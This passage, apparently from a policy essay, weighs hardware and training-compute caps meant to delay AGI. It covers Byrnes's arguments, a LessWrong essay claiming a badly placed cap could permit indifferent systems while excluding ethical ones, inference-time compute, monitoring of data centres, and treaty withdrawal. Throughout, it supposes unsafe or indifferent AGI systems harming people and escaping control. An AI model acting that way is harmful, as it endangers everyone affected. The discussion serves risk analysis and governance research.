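These calculations assume that someone already has the right software. A cap only has to stop the programs that people find while it is in force, so restricting research could keep people safe even if the hardware threshold is very low. But if Byrnes is right, that safety would come almost entirely from people not knowing how to build the system, and the cap would offer little protection once someone published the method. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, he expects that controlling it would then take something like totalitarian surveillance.

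Others think the limits are too strict, since models far above 10²⁴ FLOP have been in use for some time without causing a catastrophe. That is good evidence about those models with the software available at the time, but weaker evidence about what someone could do with the same amount of computing after several years of better algorithms. A cap set just above the largest safe model would also leave no room for error.

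### Whether a cap could exclude only the safe systems

*The Fatal AGI Hardware Gap*, an essay on LessWrong, warns that a badly placed cap could be worse than a higher one. A system that reliably avoids hurting others has to work out whom its actions would affect, while an indifferent system can skip that step, so the ethical system probably needs more hardware. If the cap falls between the two requirements, people can build the indifferent system but not the ethical one.

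One commenter replied that everyone dies if the cap is high enough to allow a superintelligence, regardless of how much computing an ethical one would need. The essay's author answered that this is true only if a superintelligence built under a higher cap would certainly be unethical. If there were a 10% chance of surviving one, a cap that ruled out every ethical system would remove that chance. The commenter thought the chance of getting an ethical system at random was infinitesimal.

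The author also accepts that more computing power makes it more likely that someone will build AGI at all, which weakens the argument considerably. Let p be the chance that someone builds it under the higher cap, q the chance under the lower one, and s the chance that a system built under the higher cap is safe. If every system that fits under the lower cap is unsafe, lowering the cap increases the danger only when

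q > p × (1 − s).

If p is 50% and s is 10%, lowering the cap would do harm only if q were above 45%, that is, only if the lower cap barely reduced the chance that anyone built AGI.

Another commenter pointed out that more safety research might reduce the hardware an ethical system needs, perhaps from a thousand times as much as an indifferent one needs to only twice as much. A temporary ban could then be very useful. The author replied that the essay was about the least hardware possible with any technology, which never changes. But what people know how to build this year matters more for deciding where to put a cap this year.

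The gap would be most dangerous under a permanent cap that people could secretly evade. Scher and colleagues intend their cap to be temporary, and suggest that one condition for lifting it could be a cautious, internationally monitored project. That project could use as much hardware as a safe system needed. Until the cap is lifted, though, someone with a hidden cluster might build an unsafe system.

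### Computing used after training

A limit on training FLOP doesn't cover the computation a model uses to answer questions. A developer could keep training below 10²⁴ FLOP, let a reasoning model work for longer on each question, and still get results that once required a larger model.

The agreement limits this by capping hardware outside monitored sites, whether it is used to train models or run them, and by extending its research restrictions to better methods for running general-purpose models. However, its definition of training excludes new ways of instructing a finished model, and Scher and colleagues accept that someone might find one that makes an old model much more capable.

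Monitored data centres are harder to control. Slow connections between chips can prevent large training runs while letting companies run existing models, but they don't show what those models are doing. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought existing models weren't obviously good enough at AI research for this lack of visibility to matter much. That assumption looks weaker now that Claude Mythos Preview has outdone Anthropic's researchers in most of the decisions the company compared.

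If models can do useful AI research, inspectors have to monitor how people use those models as well as what people train. That would be more intrusive, and it might not work. The difficulty is another reason to introduce a cap before such models exist, because a training limit can't remove capabilities that are already available.

### Whether large actors would protect everyone else

Small unmonitored machines would matter less if governments and responsible companies used their more capable systems to protect everyone else. Byrnes doubts that they would, and having better systems wouldn't stop a careless person from running one capable enough to cause a disaster. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, he compares the problem with gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous. Many intelligent people and powerful institutions could oppose this research,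 but some have tried and failed, most aren't trying, and a few are making the problem worse. Better AI systems wouldn't necessarily change what their owners choose to do. Defence may also be harder than attack, however capable the defender is.

Scher and colleagues similarly argue that AI might eventually help people fix the weaknesses in every important computer system, but that attackers could have capable AI for some time before that work is finished.

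These arguments support limits on small actors, but they don't settle what to do about large ones. If governments exempt themselves from a cap, they keep the ability both to defend others and to build something they can't control. Rivals would have good reason to demand the same exemption. If the cap applies to everyone, nobody can build a more powerful defender, so the rules have to work well enough without one.

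### What a cap could gain

The best argument for a cap is that it gives people time to make AI safe. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China stopped but did nothing about other countries, the next developer might take a couple of years to catch up. A global cap could last longer. They think even five years might reduce the risk substantially, though they doubt it would be enough.

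A cap could also slow the software progress that could weaken it. If AI researchers need large experiments to find better methods, as Gundlach and colleagues' results and one of Whitfill and Wu's two estimates suggest, limiting computing would slow their research even if the research itself weren't banned. But methods already discovered at large scale would remain available, and researchers limited to small machines would have more reason to look for methods that work well on those machines.

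Even an incomplete cap would limit how many people have large amounts of computing, and it might also limit how far a dangerous system could exceed human ability. *Thoughts on Hardware limits to Prevent AGI?* supports partial measures, such as pausing training runs or closing large clusters, partly for this reason. If the same program is likely to be more capable on a larger machine, removing the largest machines reduces the worst outcomes even if some small ones are never found. The essay goes too far when it says a program would be about a million times smarter on a 2011 supercomputer than on a Cray-1, because it treats extra speed as extra intelligence.

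The length of the delay from a cap also depends on what happens to existing chips. If governments keep them, a country that leaves the agreement could restart large training runs quickly. If they destroy the chips and the factories that make them, Scher and colleagues think rebuilding might take a decade or more. They prefer to keep the chips because people can use them for safe and valuable work. A country that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice and hand over or disable its large clusters during that time. North Korea left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built weapons despite sanctions, so a government determined to break the agreement might refuse to comply.
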